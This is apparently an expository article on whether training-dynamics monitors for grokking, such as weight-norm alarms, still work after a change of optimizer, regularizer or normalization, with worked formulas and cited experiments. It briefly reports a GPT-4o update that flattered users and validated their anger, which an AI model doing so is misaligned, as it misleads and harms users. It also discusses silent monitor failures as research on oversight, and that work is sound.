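# Do training-dynamics monitors survive a change of training recipe?

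## What training monitors are and how a recipe change can break them

A training-dynamics monitor is a measurement taken inside a neural network during training, such as the size of the weights or the geometry of the internal activations, to detect learning that the usual progress curves do not yet show. Most published monitors come from experiments that train a small transformer (the architecture behind today's language models) on a toy arithmetic task, using the AdamW optimizer and strong weight decay. Companies that train large models use other recipes, and they change them. Whether a monitor from the toy experiments still works after such a change depends on why its signal appeared in those experiments.

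### A network that learns late

The standard example is addition modulo 97, which adds two whole numbers between 0 and 96 and subtracts 97 if the sum is 97 or more, so 50 + 60 gives 13. The 97 × 97 = 9,409 possible pairs form a table of answers. The network is given some of the answers and has to work out the rest. It receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, with nothing to indicate that 51 comes after 50. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) compared the task to a Sudoku in *Grokking*.

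Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, trained a one-layer transformer on 1,882 of the pairs and held out the other 7,527. Two curves usually describe such a run, training loss and held-out accuracy. Training loss is a penalty for wrong or unsure answers on the training pairs, which training reduces. Here it is the cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the right answer. Held-out accuracy is the share of held-out pairs the network gets right, and guessing at random would score about 1%.

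Manir and Rupa repeated the run from five random starting points. All five networks reached 99% accuracy on their training pairs by step 4,000. The fastest reached 99% on the held-out pairs at step 32,000 and the slowest at step 80,000. Someone who saw only the training curves would have had little reason to continue training that long.

Power and colleagues named this late generalization grokking. According to Quanta Magazine (2024), the OpenAI team discovered it by accident when they trained a small network far past the usual stopping point. In their best-known run, on division modulo 97, the network got nearly all its training examples right within 1,000 steps but needed close to a million to do as well on the held-out examples. The length of the delay depends on the amount of training data. With plenty of data, training and held-out accuracy rise more or less together. Near the minimum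 amount needed to generalize, on a different task, removing 1% of the training data lengthened the median wait by 40 to 50%.

Grokking is the clearest known case of hidden learning, meaning a change in what a model has learned that its training loss or usual test score does not yet show. The weights keep changing through a long plateau, but neither measure shows where the change is heading. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) points out that a network with perfect training accuracy and poor test accuracy may be about to generalize or may never do so. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), which studied networks learning a different toy problem, uses the term "progress measures" for single numbers, computed from the state of the training algorithm, that reveal change during such a plateau. A training monitor uses a number of this kind.

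### Why a held-out test is not always enough

Researchers don't need a monitor to tell when a network has learned addition modulo 97. They know the skill in advance, so they can test for it at every step, and held-out accuracy rises as soon as the network can add. They use this toy task because it gives them a known answer to check a monitor against. But a developer of a large model may not know which skill or trait to test for.

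OpenAI has described two cases of this. In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users and validated their doubts and their anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company's offline evaluations generally looked good, as did its small trials with users. None of the evaluations it ran before deployment tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway and began withdrawing it three days later.

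In the other case, the use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) contrasts this habit with ordinary bugs, which show up as a failing evaluation or a spike in a training metric. Staff eventually traced it to a reward signal for the optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". Once they suspected the cause, they could chart these mentions over the course of training. Counting a word is a very simple test, but someone has to think of counting that word first.

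Neither case shows that a monitor would have helped. OpenAI does not report that any measurement of weights or activations flagged either trait. At best, staff would have learned from an alarm that something was changing, and would then have had to find out what. Even that would be useful if the alarm came early enough. *Benchmark Shadows* (2026), a study of how training data shapes language models, argues on similar grounds for tools that combine performance tests with measurements of a network's internal structure.

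### The parts of a monitor

A training monitor has a measured quantity, a baseline to compare it with, an alarm rule, and a claim about what the alarm means. The grokking detector in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (Wang, Ying and Kanamori, 2026) has all four.

At each training step, the monitor records the log-probability that the network gives to the correct answer on each of 100 fixed training examples, and summarizes those 100 values by 19 quantiles. Within a short window of training, it fits a linear rule for how the quantiles move from step to step. The monitored quantity is the error of that rule, which grows when the network's outputs shift in a way that no simple trend describes. The alarm fires when the error exceeds ten times a baseline, taken from the same run, in two consecutive windows. The claim is only that, in small transformers on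 modular arithmetic, an alarm marks a stretch of training that may contain the transition and deserves inspection, not that it predicts grokking universally.

A monitor is defined by both the quantity it tracks and what that quantity is supposed to indicate. *Summer-22B* (2026), a report on training a large video model, describes checking whether the size of each layer's weights stays within a range predicted by theory. Weights outside that range are treated as a warning that the run is unstable. A grokking researcher might track the same weights for a sign that generalization is near, but that would be a different monitor. Evidence that the first monitor catches instability would not show that the second catches generalization.

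Evaluating an alarm also requires a definition of the event it is meant to predict. Wang and colleagues define the event as the first step at which test accuracy crosses 99%. Lead time is the number of training steps between the alarm and the event. If the event comes at step 32,000, an alarm at step 30,000 has a lead time of 2,000 steps, and an alarm at step 33,000 has a lead time of −1,000. A missed event is one for which no alarm fires. A false alarm is an alarm in a run where the event never happens, and the false-alarm rate is the share of such runs in which the alarm fires. Wang and colleagues report lead times and false alarms together because an alarm that fired at the first step of every run would have a long lead time but a false-alarm rate of 100%.

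### What goes into a recipe

The training recipe for a run is the choice of optimizer, learning rate, learning-rate schedule, regularizer, loss function and architecture.

The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes in the weights. A gradient gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) steps in the opposite direction, W ← W − ηG, where W is a matrix of weights, η is the learning rate and G is the gradient, usually computed on a random batch of examples. Many versions replace G with momentum, a running sum of past gradients.

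AdamW is a variant of Adam, an optimizer that divides each weight's step by a running estimate of how large that weight's gradients tend to be, so that a weight with small gradients moves about as far as one with large gradients. AdamW adds weight decay as a separate operation that shrinks every weight at each step by the fraction ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay coefficient. Weight decay is a regularizer, which means it biases training toward certain solutions, in this case ones with small weights. The older practice was to add a penalty on large weights to the loss. Adam then rescales the penalty's gradient along with the rest of the gradient, and, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, some kinds of weights decay much more strongly than others.

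In Manir and Rupa's transformer runs, η was 0.001 and λ was 1, so weight decay shrank every weight by 0.1% per step. A weight that received no gradient would have halved in about 700 steps, and the runs lasted for tens of thousands of steps. Power and colleagues used the same two values in most of their experiments, because weight decay more than halved the data the network needed compared with most of the alternatives they tried. However, their million-step division run used plain Adam with no weight decay, so grokking can happen without the decay that many grokking monitors depend on.

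SGD and Adam compute the update for each entry of a weight matrix separately, while Muon computes it from the matrix as a whole. Wang (2026), in *The Active Ingredient in Muon's Grokking*, writes the momentum matrix as UΣVᵀ, a decomposition that splits any matrix into separate directions (the columns of U and V) and a strength for each (the diagonal entries of Σ). Muon sets all the strengths to 1 and updates the weights with UVᵀ. If the momentum is ten times stronger in one direction than in another, SGD moves the weights ten times further along the stronger one, while Muon moves them equally far along both. Computing UVᵀ exactly takes a lot of compute for large matrices, so in practice Muon approximates it with a few rounds of matrix multiplication, called the Newton–Schulz iteration.

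AdamW was the standard optimizer for language models for years, but *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (Magakyan, Parrilo and Ozdaglar, 2026) lists Kimi-K2, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the recent models trained with Muon. Such recipes usually combine Muon with another optimizer. The developers of DeepSeek-V4 kept AdamW for the embedding (the table that turns input symbols into vectors), the final prediction layer and a few smaller parts (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). A monitor that measures the embedding in a "Muon run" like this one therefore measures a matrix that AdamW updates.

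Normalization layers are part of the architecture. LayerNorm shifts and rescales a vector of activations so that its entries have mean zero and a fixed spread, while RMSNorm only rescales. Both remove the vector's original length, so the weights that feed directly into the layer can double in size with practically no effect on what the network computes.

### How a new recipe breaks an old monitor

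Suppose that a team has tuned a monitor on AdamW runs with strong weight decay, and then changes the recipe.

A recipe change may break the link between the monitored quantity and learning. Suppose the team tracks the weight norm, the overall size of the weights, because on one account of grokking, from *Omnigrok* (2022), memorizing solutions have larger norms than solutions that generalize. The alarm fires when the norm has fallen 20% from its peak. The team then switches to an optimizer that resets every weight matrix to a fixed norm after each step. The network still learns to add, but the alarm cannot fire because the norm cannot fall. Adjusting the threshold does not help, since the norm is now the same in runs that generalize and runs that do not. *MuonGS* (2026) tests similar optimizers, variants of Muon that control the norm directly and have no decay coefficient to tune.

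In other cases the link holds but the values change. Suppose a score for the complexity of the network's activations drops from 60 to 20 in every run that generalizes under the old recipe. The team sets its alarm at 40 and gets a lead time of 3,000 steps. After the team adds normalization layers, the score drops from 100 to 50, so the alarm never goes off. A baseline from the same run, like the one Wang and colleagues use, gives some protection against a change of level but none against a change of timing. A few runs with known outcomes under the new recipe are enough to reset the threshold. But if the new recipe delays the drop until after the network has generalized, the alarm can only confirm the event, whatever the threshold.

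A new recipe may also lead the network to learn a different solution. Transformers that master modular addition often do it with sines and cosines, using what researchers call a Fourier circuit. A team could monitor the formation of this circuit by scoring how strongly a few frequencies dominate the embedding. If a new optimizer led the network to a method that adds just as well but uses all the frequencies, the score would stay low. It would correctly indicate that the Fourier circuit had not formed, but the team would be wrong to conclude that the network cannot add. To repair the monitor, someone would have to work out what the new solution is.

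In each of these examples, the event happens but the alarm does not fire. This is a silent failure, because the monitor's output looks the same as it would in a run where the network learned nothing new. On the toy task, held-out accuracy reveals the failure. For a trait that nobody has thought to test, there is no such measurement, and the team may well conclude that the network did not learn anything new.

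A change of recipe can remove the event that a monitor is meant to detect. In one of Manir and Rupa's settings, for example, four-layer networks without attention trained with SGD failed to generalize within 400,000 steps from any of five starting points. A monitor that raised no alarm during those runs would have been working properly. To tell whether a missing alarm is correct or a failure, a team needs runs under the new recipe in which it already knows from another measurement whether the event happened.

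## Weight norm under weight decay

The weight norm is among the easiest quantities to monitor because it can be computed from the weights alone. When a network groks under weight decay, the norm usually rises while the network memorizes its training examples and falls before it generalizes. *Omnigrok* plots this for a one-layer transformer learning addition modulo 113, trained with AdamW at a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay coefficient of 1. The norm was highest while the network fitted only its training data, and it had dropped below its starting value by the time the network generalized. A falling norm therefore seems a natural sign that generalization is coming, but whether it remains one under a new recipe depends on what causes the fall and whether the fall causes the network to generalize.

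### Why the norm rises and then falls

The rise comes from the loss function. The network outputs a score, called a logit, for each possible answer, and cross-entropy depends on how far the right answer's logit is above the others. Suppose there are two possible answers and the right one's logit is 2 higher. The network then gives the right answer a probability of 88%, and the loss is 0.13. Doubling both logits increases the difference to 4 and the probability to 98%, which cuts the loss to 0.02, although the answer was already right. Gradient descent can enlarge the logits by enlarging the weights, so the norm can keep growing after training accuracy reaches 100%.

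Weight decay counteracts this growth, more strongly as the weights get larger. Meanwhile, larger logits reduce the loss less and less as the probability of the correct answer nears 100%. Eventually decay removes more than the gradient adds, and the norm peaks. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on modular addition, and its norm peaked near step 340. Infrequent logging can miss a peak that early. Manir and Rupa recorded the norm every 2,000 steps and describe only a fall from initialization.

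This explains why the norm stops rising, but not why the network generalizes as the norm falls. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) propose that two kinds of circuit (internal mechanisms that turn inputs into logits) compete. A memorizing circuit forms quickly but works only on the training examples, while a generalizing circuit forms slowly and works on unseen examples too. The generalizing circuit is also more efficient, meaning that it produces equally large logits with smaller weights.

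Suppose the memorizing circuit needs a norm of 60 to reach certain logits and the generalizing circuit needs 40. In the simplest form of weight decay, the loss includes a penalty proportional to half the squared norm, which is 1,800 for the memorizing circuit and 800 for the generalizing one. Both circuits give the right answers on the training set, so moving from the first to the second lowers the penalty without reducing training accuracy. Gradient descent therefore strengthens the generalizing circuit and weakens the memorizing one. This shift lowers the total norm and raises held-out accuracy.

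Varma and colleagues tested the idea by measuring the efficiency of each circuit separately. They trained some networks on random labels so that they could only memorize. The more examples such a network had to memorize, the larger the norm it needed to produce the same logits. Networks that had generalized needed the same norm whatever the size of the training set. So when the training set is small enough, memorizing requires a smaller norm than generalizing. To check this, they took networks that had learned the whole addition table and continued training them on a small part of it. Held-out accuracy fell from 100% to nearly zero, which they call "ungrokking".

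Ungrokking is a problem for a norm monitor. On the efficiency account, weight decay moves the network toward whichever circuit needs less norm, which on a small training set is the memorizing one. The norm should then fall as the network loses the ability to generalize. *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (Lyu, Jin and colleagues, 2023) constructs a case with a similar outcome and no change of data. A network trained on 32 examples to sort points into two classes soon reached 100% test accuracy, but after much longer training with weight decay, its accuracy dropped to nearly 50%, which is chance level. A falling norm is thus a sign that weight decay is changing the solution, which may then generalize better or worse.

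The efficiency account also has a gap, because it relies on weight decay and networks sometimes grok without any. Varma and colleagues call this its biggest limitation, and they suspect that gradient descent itself has a weaker effect in the same direction.

### How long the fall takes

Once the network fits its training data, the gradient of the loss is close to zero and, under plain SGD, weight decay does most of the work. Each step multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ the decay coefficient. After t steps, a norm that started at w₀ has shrunk to

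w(t) = (1 − ηλ)ᵗ w₀ ≈ w₀ exp(−ηλt).

If the network generalizes when the norm reaches some value w_c, setting w(t) = w_c and solving for t gives the delay:

t ≈ ln(w₀ / w_c) / (ηλ).

Halving the learning rate or the decay coefficient doubles the delay. The starting norm matters much less because the delay depends on its logarithm. With η = 0.001 and λ = 1, doubling the starting norm adds about 690 steps, however large it was.

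*Omnigrok* tested how the time to generalize depends on weight decay. In transformers learning modular addition, this time was inversely proportional to the decay coefficient across roughly two orders of magnitude. In networks classifying handwritten digits, the inverse relationship held only for coefficients between about 0.1 and 1. Below that range, the networks generalized sooner than the relationship predicts.

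The sweeps by Manir and Rupa give the formula mixed support, with a better fit for their SGD runs than for their AdamW runs. In multilayer perceptrons trained with SGD, raising the decay coefficient tenfold, from 0.0001 to 0.001, cut the mean delay from 220,000 steps to 25,333, a factor of 8.7 where the formula predicts 10. In transformers trained with AdamW, a tenfold increase from 0.1 to 1 cut it by a factor of only 4.6. Between 0.5 and 2, the mean delay rose from 35,333 steps to 65,333, although the formula predicts a fall to a quarter. This rise may be chance, since they had only three runs per setting and the delays varied widely.

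Lyu and colleagues proved a version of the formula for networks that start with large weights and train with little decay. If the starting weights are scaled up by a factor α, the solution changes abruptly near time (1/λ) ln α, or after about ln α / (ηλ) steps. Before then, the weights are so large that a tiny change in their direction is enough to fit the training data, so the network keeps nearly the same features while its weights shrink. Once the weights are too small for this, their direction must change substantially to keep fitting the data.

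In one of their demonstrations, η was 0.002 and λ was 0.0001, so the timescale 1/(ηλ) was 5 million steps. The network fitted its training data within a million steps and generalized after about ten million. In Manir and Rupa's transformer runs at λ = 1, the timescale was 1,000 steps. A team that used the same fixed waiting time for both recipes would be wrong by a factor of thousands.

### A calibrated formula for AdamW

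The derivation assumes that the gradient step vanishes once the network fits its data. Under AdamW it does not, because the optimizer's rescaling lets even small gradients produce sizeable steps. These steps partly offset the decay. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, measured the effect in one-layer transformers and found that the norm shrank at about a quarter of the expected rate. They added a correction factor κ to the formula:

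delay ≈ ln(V_mem / V*) / (2κηλ).

Here V_mem is the squared norm when the network first fits its training data, and V* is the squared norm at which it generalizes. The 2 appears because a squared norm shrinks twice as fast as the norm. The values κ = 0.252 and V* = 2,501 (a norm of about 50) came from one group of runs on arithmetic modulo 97 with η = 0.001 and λ = 1. A transformer in that group had a norm of about 109 when it finished memorizing, so the formula gives a delay of about 3,100 steps, compared with an observed delay of about 2,800.

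The forecast's agreement with the runs used to set its constants doesn't test it. On 26 other runs, which used different learning rates and decay coefficients and had delays that varied 41-fold, the average error was 17.7%. That is about as good as a forecast can be, because repeated runs with the same settings differed by about 20%. Over all 46 held-out runs, including MLPs and other moduli, the error was 23.3%, but for addition modulo 53 it reached 67%. The value of κ also varied between architectures. It was 0.37 in one two-layer transformer and 0.175 in another, so using one's value for the other would put the forecast off by about a factor of two.

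Truong and colleagues describe two settings in which the formula has nothing to predict. One is sparse parity, a task in which the network must work out which 3 of 20 input bits matter and whether an odd number of them are 1. In all three runs, training and held-out accuracy both reached 99% within 100 steps, and the norm ended higher than it had been when the network first fitted its data. The norm usually ends lower, so an alarm triggered by a falling norm would miss the rise in held-out accuracy. Three runs at one setting do not show that this holds for sparse parity in general, and other networks did grok on a version of the task in the clamp study by Truong, Doan and colleagues.

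The other setting is modular addition with SGD without momentum, at the learning rate and decay that worked for AdamW. None of the three networks got more than 1.9% of the training examples right in 20,000 steps, against about 1% for guessing. Truong and colleagues attribute this to decay overwhelming the gradient before the network could memorize anything. If so, the norm fell toward zero, and an alarm on a falling norm would have fired in a network that had learned nothing. Manir and Rupa found a similar limit in their MLPs, where no network fitted the training data at twice the best decay coefficient. A norm alarm should at least wait until training accuracy is high.

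### What the norm is when networks generalize

An alarm with a fixed threshold depends on different networks generalizing at the same norm. Manir and Rupa measured the norm at generalization in six configurations, with one run of each. They used the root-mean-square norm, which is the ordinary norm divided by the square root of the number of weights. The five networks of width 512 (the size of their internal vectors) generalized at a norm of 0.0219 ± 0.0032, and the one of width 256 generalized at 0.0695.

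Suppose a team takes the average seriously and sets its alarm to fire when the norm falls to 0.022.

| Network | Optimizer | Decay coefficient | Delay in steps | Norm at generalization | Alarm at 0.022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP with GELU, width 256 | SGD | 0.002 | 32,000 | 0.0695 | late or never |
| MLP with GELU, width 512 | SGD | 0.0005 | 54,000 | 0.0236 | late or never |
| MLP with GELU, width 512 | SGD | 0.001 | 26,000 | 0.0225 | late or never |
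| Transformer, width 512 | AdamW | 1 | 58,000 | 0.0254 | late or never |
| Transformer, width 512 | AdamW | 5 | 12,000 | 0.0160 | early |
| MLP with ReLU, width 512 | SGD | 0.0005 | 180,000 | 0.0219 | at about the same time |

GELU and ReLU are activation functions, the nonlinear steps between layers. In four of the six configurations, the norm was still above 0.022 when the network generalized, so an alarm set at that threshold would come late, if at all. A threshold of 0.026 would catch generalization in time in all five wide networks but miss it in the narrow one, and the team would need to have seen these results to choose that threshold.

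Manir and Rupa interpret their data as evidence for a threshold norm that depends on network width, with the other choices affecting only how fast the norm gets there. Their main example is that ReLU and GELU networks generalized at almost the same norm, 0.0219 and 0.0225, although the ReLU network took 6.9 times as long. However, the GELU network in that comparison had twice the weight decay. Compared with the GELU network with equal decay, the ReLU network took 3.3 times as long, and the norms were 0.0219 for ReLU and 0.0236 for GELU. The two transformers differ only in their decay coefficient, but one generalized at a norm 1.6 times that of the other, which width cannot explain.

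The timing of an alarm on these transformers would also be hard to control. If κ is 0.24, as in the first-passage runs, the norm of the transformer with a decay coefficient of 1 would need about 6,700 steps to fall from its initial 0.126 to 0.0254. The network took 58,000 steps to generalize after fitting its data. Most of that time probably passed on the low plateau that Manir and Rupa describe, where the norm hardly changes. On such a plateau, a threshold set slightly too high triggers the alarm tens of thousands of steps early, and one set slightly too low may never trigger it. One likely reason for the long wait is that these networks were trained on 20% of the addition table, compared with 40% for the first-passage networks, and having less data delays generalization without slowing the decay.

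Truong, Doan and colleagues varied one factor at a time in MLPs trained with AdamW and found much less variation in the norm at generalization. For addition modulo 59 with a decay coefficient of 1, the ordinary norm at generalization stayed between 54.8 and 56.4 as the share of the addition table used for training rose from 30% to 65%. With a coefficient of 3, it stayed at about 49 across a tenfold range of learning rates, while the time to generalize changed sevenfold.

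This value, called the critical norm, is constant only within a recipe. It rose from 49 to 55 to 63 as the decay coefficient fell from 3 to 1 to 0.3. It also rose with the modulus, from 42 for addition modulo 29 to 67 for addition modulo 97. An alarm set to 55 for a decay coefficient of 1 would come too late at a coefficient of 0.3 and early at a coefficient of 3.

### Holding the norm in place

These measurements cannot show whether a falling norm causes a network to generalize or whether both result from longer training. To test this, Truong, Doan and colleagues let a network memorize its training data, then rescaled all its weights at every step to hold the norm at a chosen multiple ρ of the critical norm. The optimizer could still change the direction of the weights. If the critical norm were a strict threshold, a network held above it would never generalize.

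Networks generalized at every fixed norm tested. On addition modulo 59, with 16 runs per setting, the median time to generalize was 1,492 steps at ρ = 0.85, 4,077 at ρ = 1 and 13,426 at ρ = 1.15. At ρ = 1.3 the median was about 28,000 steps, and no network generalized before step 20,000. If the experiment had stopped at that step, holding the norm this high would have seemed to prevent grokking.

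Up to about ρ = 1.25, the time to generalize grew in proportion to exp(αρ), with α close to 7.5. The same exponent fitted four different moduli. Holding the norm 10% higher adds 0.1 to ρ, which multiplies the delay by exp(0.75), or about 2.1. For a one-layer attention model, α was 15.45, so the same 10% multiplies the delay by exp(1.545), or about 4.7. That model did not use LayerNorm, and LayerNorm weakens the link between the total norm and what the network computes. A 10% difference in the norm would be easy to overlook on a training chart, but in this model it lengthens the delay from 6,600 steps to about 31,000.

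The results depart from the exponential law at both high and low ρ. At ρ = 1.3, the MLP generalized in about 70% of the time the law predicts. Networks learning addition modulo 31 failed to generalize within the budget when held at ρ = 0.85, perhaps because the weights were too small to form the solution efficiently. The learning rate had a weaker effect than the norm. Raising it eightfold shortened the time to generalize by a factor of 1.7 to 3.2, depending on the norm.

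Part of the effect may be ordinary regularization. Networks held below the critical norm generalized about as fast as free networks that reached the same norm through stronger decay. Truong, Doan and colleagues argue that the delay above the critical norm is different, because no decay setting brings a free network to norms of 63 to 71. But their comparison used only decay coefficients of 1 and above, and they report elsewhere that free networks with a coefficient of 0.3 generalize at a norm of about 63. Weaker decay might therefore reproduce some of the delay. The clamped networks still show that a network can generalize at a norm well above its critical norm.

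A brief change in the weight norm has very little effect on when a network generalizes. In one set of experiments, rescaling the weights once by as much as 30% in either direction changed the time to generalize by no more than about 15%. Similarly, in the first-passage study by Truong and colleagues, shrinking all the weights by 10% just after memorization changed the median delay by only 80 steps, though with three runs the study could have missed a moderate effect. The weights have to change direction for the network to generalize, and shrinking them all by the same fraction leaves their direction unchanged. In the study's normal runs, the weights turned about 47 degrees between memorization and generalization. When the researchers froze the norm or switched off decay, the weights turned only 10 to 13 degrees, and none of the six networks generalized within 30,000 steps.

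Networks in the clamp experiments generalized at a fixed norm. The frozen networks did not do so within 30,000 steps, probably because they were held further above the critical norm. Their memorization norm of about 109 was roughly twice the norm of 50 at which such networks normally generalize, while the clamp experiments went no further than 1.3 times the critical norm. If the delay before generalization keeps growing steeply beyond that, 30,000 steps would be far too few.

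### Threshold or rate

The threshold reading is that the network generalizes when its norm falls to a certain value. The rate reading is that the norm affects how quickly the network moves toward a general solution, which it can reach at many different norms. The critical norm clusters tightly within a recipe, which supports the threshold reading. The clamp experiments are evidence against it, and so is the one-time rescaling, which should have produced early generalization if reaching the value were enough.

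Lyu and colleagues add a mathematical objection to the threshold reading. In many common networks without normalization layers, multiplying every weight by c multiplies every logit by cᴸ, where L is a fixed number such as the number of layers. For example, doubling the weights of a two-layer network quadruples every logit, so the highest logit stays the highest. A network can therefore give the same answers at any norm, which means the norm alone cannot determine whether those answers generalize and can matter only through its effect on training.

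The rate reading can also explain most of the clustering. If a 10% higher norm doubles the wait, a network makes most of its progress near the end of the norm's fall. Runs with the same decay would then tend to generalize at similar norms, and runs with weaker decay at higher ones, because their norm falls more slowly. Raising the learning rate speeds up the fall, and the clamp experiments suggest that it speeds up learning by less, so the critical norm should change with the learning rate. It did not in the runs with a decay coefficient of 3, and this remains unexplained. Still, of the rate reading and a strict threshold, only the rate reading fits the interventions.

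An alarm set at the critical norm would never go off during a run clamped at ρ = 1.15, even though the network would generalize after about 13,400 steps. A team that took the threshold literally would conclude that the network had only memorized. On the rate reading, a high norm means only that generalization is likely to take longer, so the team would have reason to keep training.

The norm may be more useful for forecasting generalization than for triggering an alarm. A team could record the norm when the network first fits its training data and use the calibrated formula to estimate when it will generalize. If the team halves the decay coefficient, the formula roughly doubles the expected wait, whereas a fixed threshold on the norm stays the same. The forecast needs a few completed runs to estimate κ and V* for the architecture and task, and it assumes that the network will generalize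 at all. In the ungrokking and sparse-parity experiments, the formula would predict a time for generalization even though the network does not generalize or already has.

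## Weight norm under other regularizers, optimizers and normalization layers

Weight decay pushes the L2 norm down at every step, so a falling norm may be only an effect of weight decay rather than a sign of generalization. Replacing weight decay with a different regularizer can help distinguish the two. Networks trained with a different regularizer can generalize while their L2 norm rises, and a monitor that relies on a falling norm would then miss the generalization.

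### Penalties on other norms

Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025), in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, trained MLPs on 40% of the table for addition modulo 97, with a penalty on the L2, L1 or nuclear norm of the weights. The networks grokked under all three penalties. The L2 penalty is the counterpart of weight decay. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, and penalizing it favors sparse solutions, in which most weights are zero. The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, which are the strengths in the decomposition that Muon uses. Penalizing it favors low-rank solutions, in which only a few directions have any strength. With the L1 penalty, the networks generalized even though their L2 norm rose.

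A problem with two weights shows how this can happen. Suppose the correct weights are (0, 1) and the only training example requires a₁ + 2a₂ = 2. Many pairs of weights fit the example, and (0.4, 0.8) has the smallest L2 norm among them, at 0.89, compared with 1 for the correct pair. An L2 penalty therefore leads to weights that fit the example but give wrong answers on other inputs. The L1 norm of (0.4, 0.8) is 1.2, compared with 1 for the correct pair, so an L1 penalty moves the weights to (0, 1). During this move, the L1 norm falls by 17% and the L2 norm rises by 12%.

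The same reasoning applies to larger networks. Once a network fits its training data, the gradient of the loss is nearly zero, and the rest of the update lowers the penalty. Training therefore reduces the penalized norm, while other norms may rise or fall.

Notsawo and colleagues prove a theorem about how long this takes. If the penalty is weak enough, the network first fits its training data while its weights stay close to their starting values. The penalty then slowly moves the weights. To bring the penalized norm within about δ/2 of its lowest value among the solutions that fit the data, training needs roughly

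D² / (ηβδ)

further steps, where η is the learning rate, β is the strength of the penalty, and D is the distance from the weights at memorization to the nearest minimum of the penalized loss. As with weight decay, halving the learning rate or the strength doubles the delay.

The starting weights affect the delay differently under an L1 penalty than under weight decay. Weight decay removes a fixed fraction of each weight per step, so the delay depends only on the logarithm of the starting norm. An L1 penalty removes a fixed amount per step, ηβ, where η is the learning rate and β is the penalty strength. In one of the experiments by Notsawo and colleagues, η was 0.1 and β was 0.00001, so an unneeded weight of 0.1 takes about 100,000 steps to reach zero and a weight of 0.2 takes about 200,000. A forecast built on the weight-decay formula would get the effect of the starting weights wrong, even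 with the right constants for η and β.

Reaching a low penalty helps only if the low-penalty solution is correct. Notsawo and colleagues also studied a linear problem with 100 unknown weights, 5 of them nonzero, and 30 measurements. Training with an L1 penalty recovered the correct weights after a long delay. With an L2 penalty and large starting weights, the error in the learned weights changed abruptly as the norm fell, but it never came close to zero. An alarm on the falling L2 norm would have fired for a model that could not generalize.

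Architecture can also replace the penalty. Notsawo and colleagues wrote each weight in the linear problem as a product of two or more trainable numbers and initialized those numbers to small values. Gradient descent then found the sparse solution without a penalty, so the training recipe includes no norm that would indicate what to monitor.

### Rising norms without weight decay

Two other studies report rising norms in neural networks trained without a penalty. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) trained MLPs on 40% of the addition table modulo 113. With ordinary cross-entropy and no weight decay, held-out accuracy stayed at chance. With a loss modified to use StableMax, which avoids a rounding error explained below, the same kind of network grokked, and its weight norm increased substantially while it did.

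In *When Data Falls Short*, Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) trained one-layer transformers with Adam and no weight decay, and also with StableMax. A network trained on 30% of the table for arithmetic modulo 107 did not grok within 15,000 iterations. It did grok with distillation, which trains a network to match the output probabilities of another network, the teacher. The teacher had already grokked arithmetic modulo 113. With only 20% of the table, no network generalized within 30,000 iterations without a teacher, with or without weight decay. With a teacher, networks generalized under both optimizers, and the weight norm kept rising.

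Singh and colleagues conclude that grokking needs neither weight decay nor a falling norm. Their Adam runs support this only for distillation, because the teacher's probabilities give the student information that the answers alone do not. The StableMax runs by Prieto and colleagues are clearer evidence, since those networks trained on the ordinary answers. In both cases, a monitor that detects grokking by a fall in the norm would give no signal when grokking happened.

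### How the optimizer limits the norm

Muon with weight decay puts a ceiling on how large a weight matrix can become. Each step first shrinks the matrix and then subtracts an update O = UVᵀ, whose singular values are all 1:

W ← (1 − ηλ)W − ηO.

Let s be the largest singular value of W, also called its spectral norm. The largest singular value of a sum is at most the sum of the largest singular values, so after one step

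s_new ≤ (1 − ηλ)s + η.

Subtracting 1/λ from both sides and rearranging gives

s_new − 1/λ ≤ (1 − ηλ)(s − 1/λ).

As long as ηλ is below 1, a matrix whose largest singular value is under the ceiling of 1/λ stays under it. If the largest singular value starts above the ceiling, the excess shrinks by at least the fraction ηλ per step. With a decay coefficient λ of 0.1, the ceiling is 10, and halving λ doubles it.

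Chen, Li and Liu (2025), in *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints*, prove this bound and show that Muon with weight decay in effect minimizes the loss subject to the ceiling. *Muon as a Residual Connection* (2026) equivalently describes each step as a weighted average of the current matrix and a matrix whose norm equals the ceiling. Some versions of Muon scale the update by a factor that depends on the matrix's shape, which scales the ceiling by the same factor. The Newton–Schulz approximation also makes the ceiling slightly inexact.

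Networks usually start below this ceiling. *Convergence Bound and Critical Batch Size of Muon Optimizer* (2025) used decay coefficients of at most 0.2, which puts the ceiling on the largest singular value at 5 or higher, while a square matrix with standard random initialization starts at about 2 to 3. The norm can therefore rise under such a recipe, and an alarm designed to detect the fall seen with AdamW at a coefficient of 1 may have nothing to detect.

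AdamW's limit is much looser than Muon's. Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, prove that if AdamW converges when each step uses the full dataset, every individual weight ends up between −1/λ and 1/λ. For a 128 × 128 matrix with λ = 1, this allows the largest singular value to reach 128, compared with 1 under Muon.

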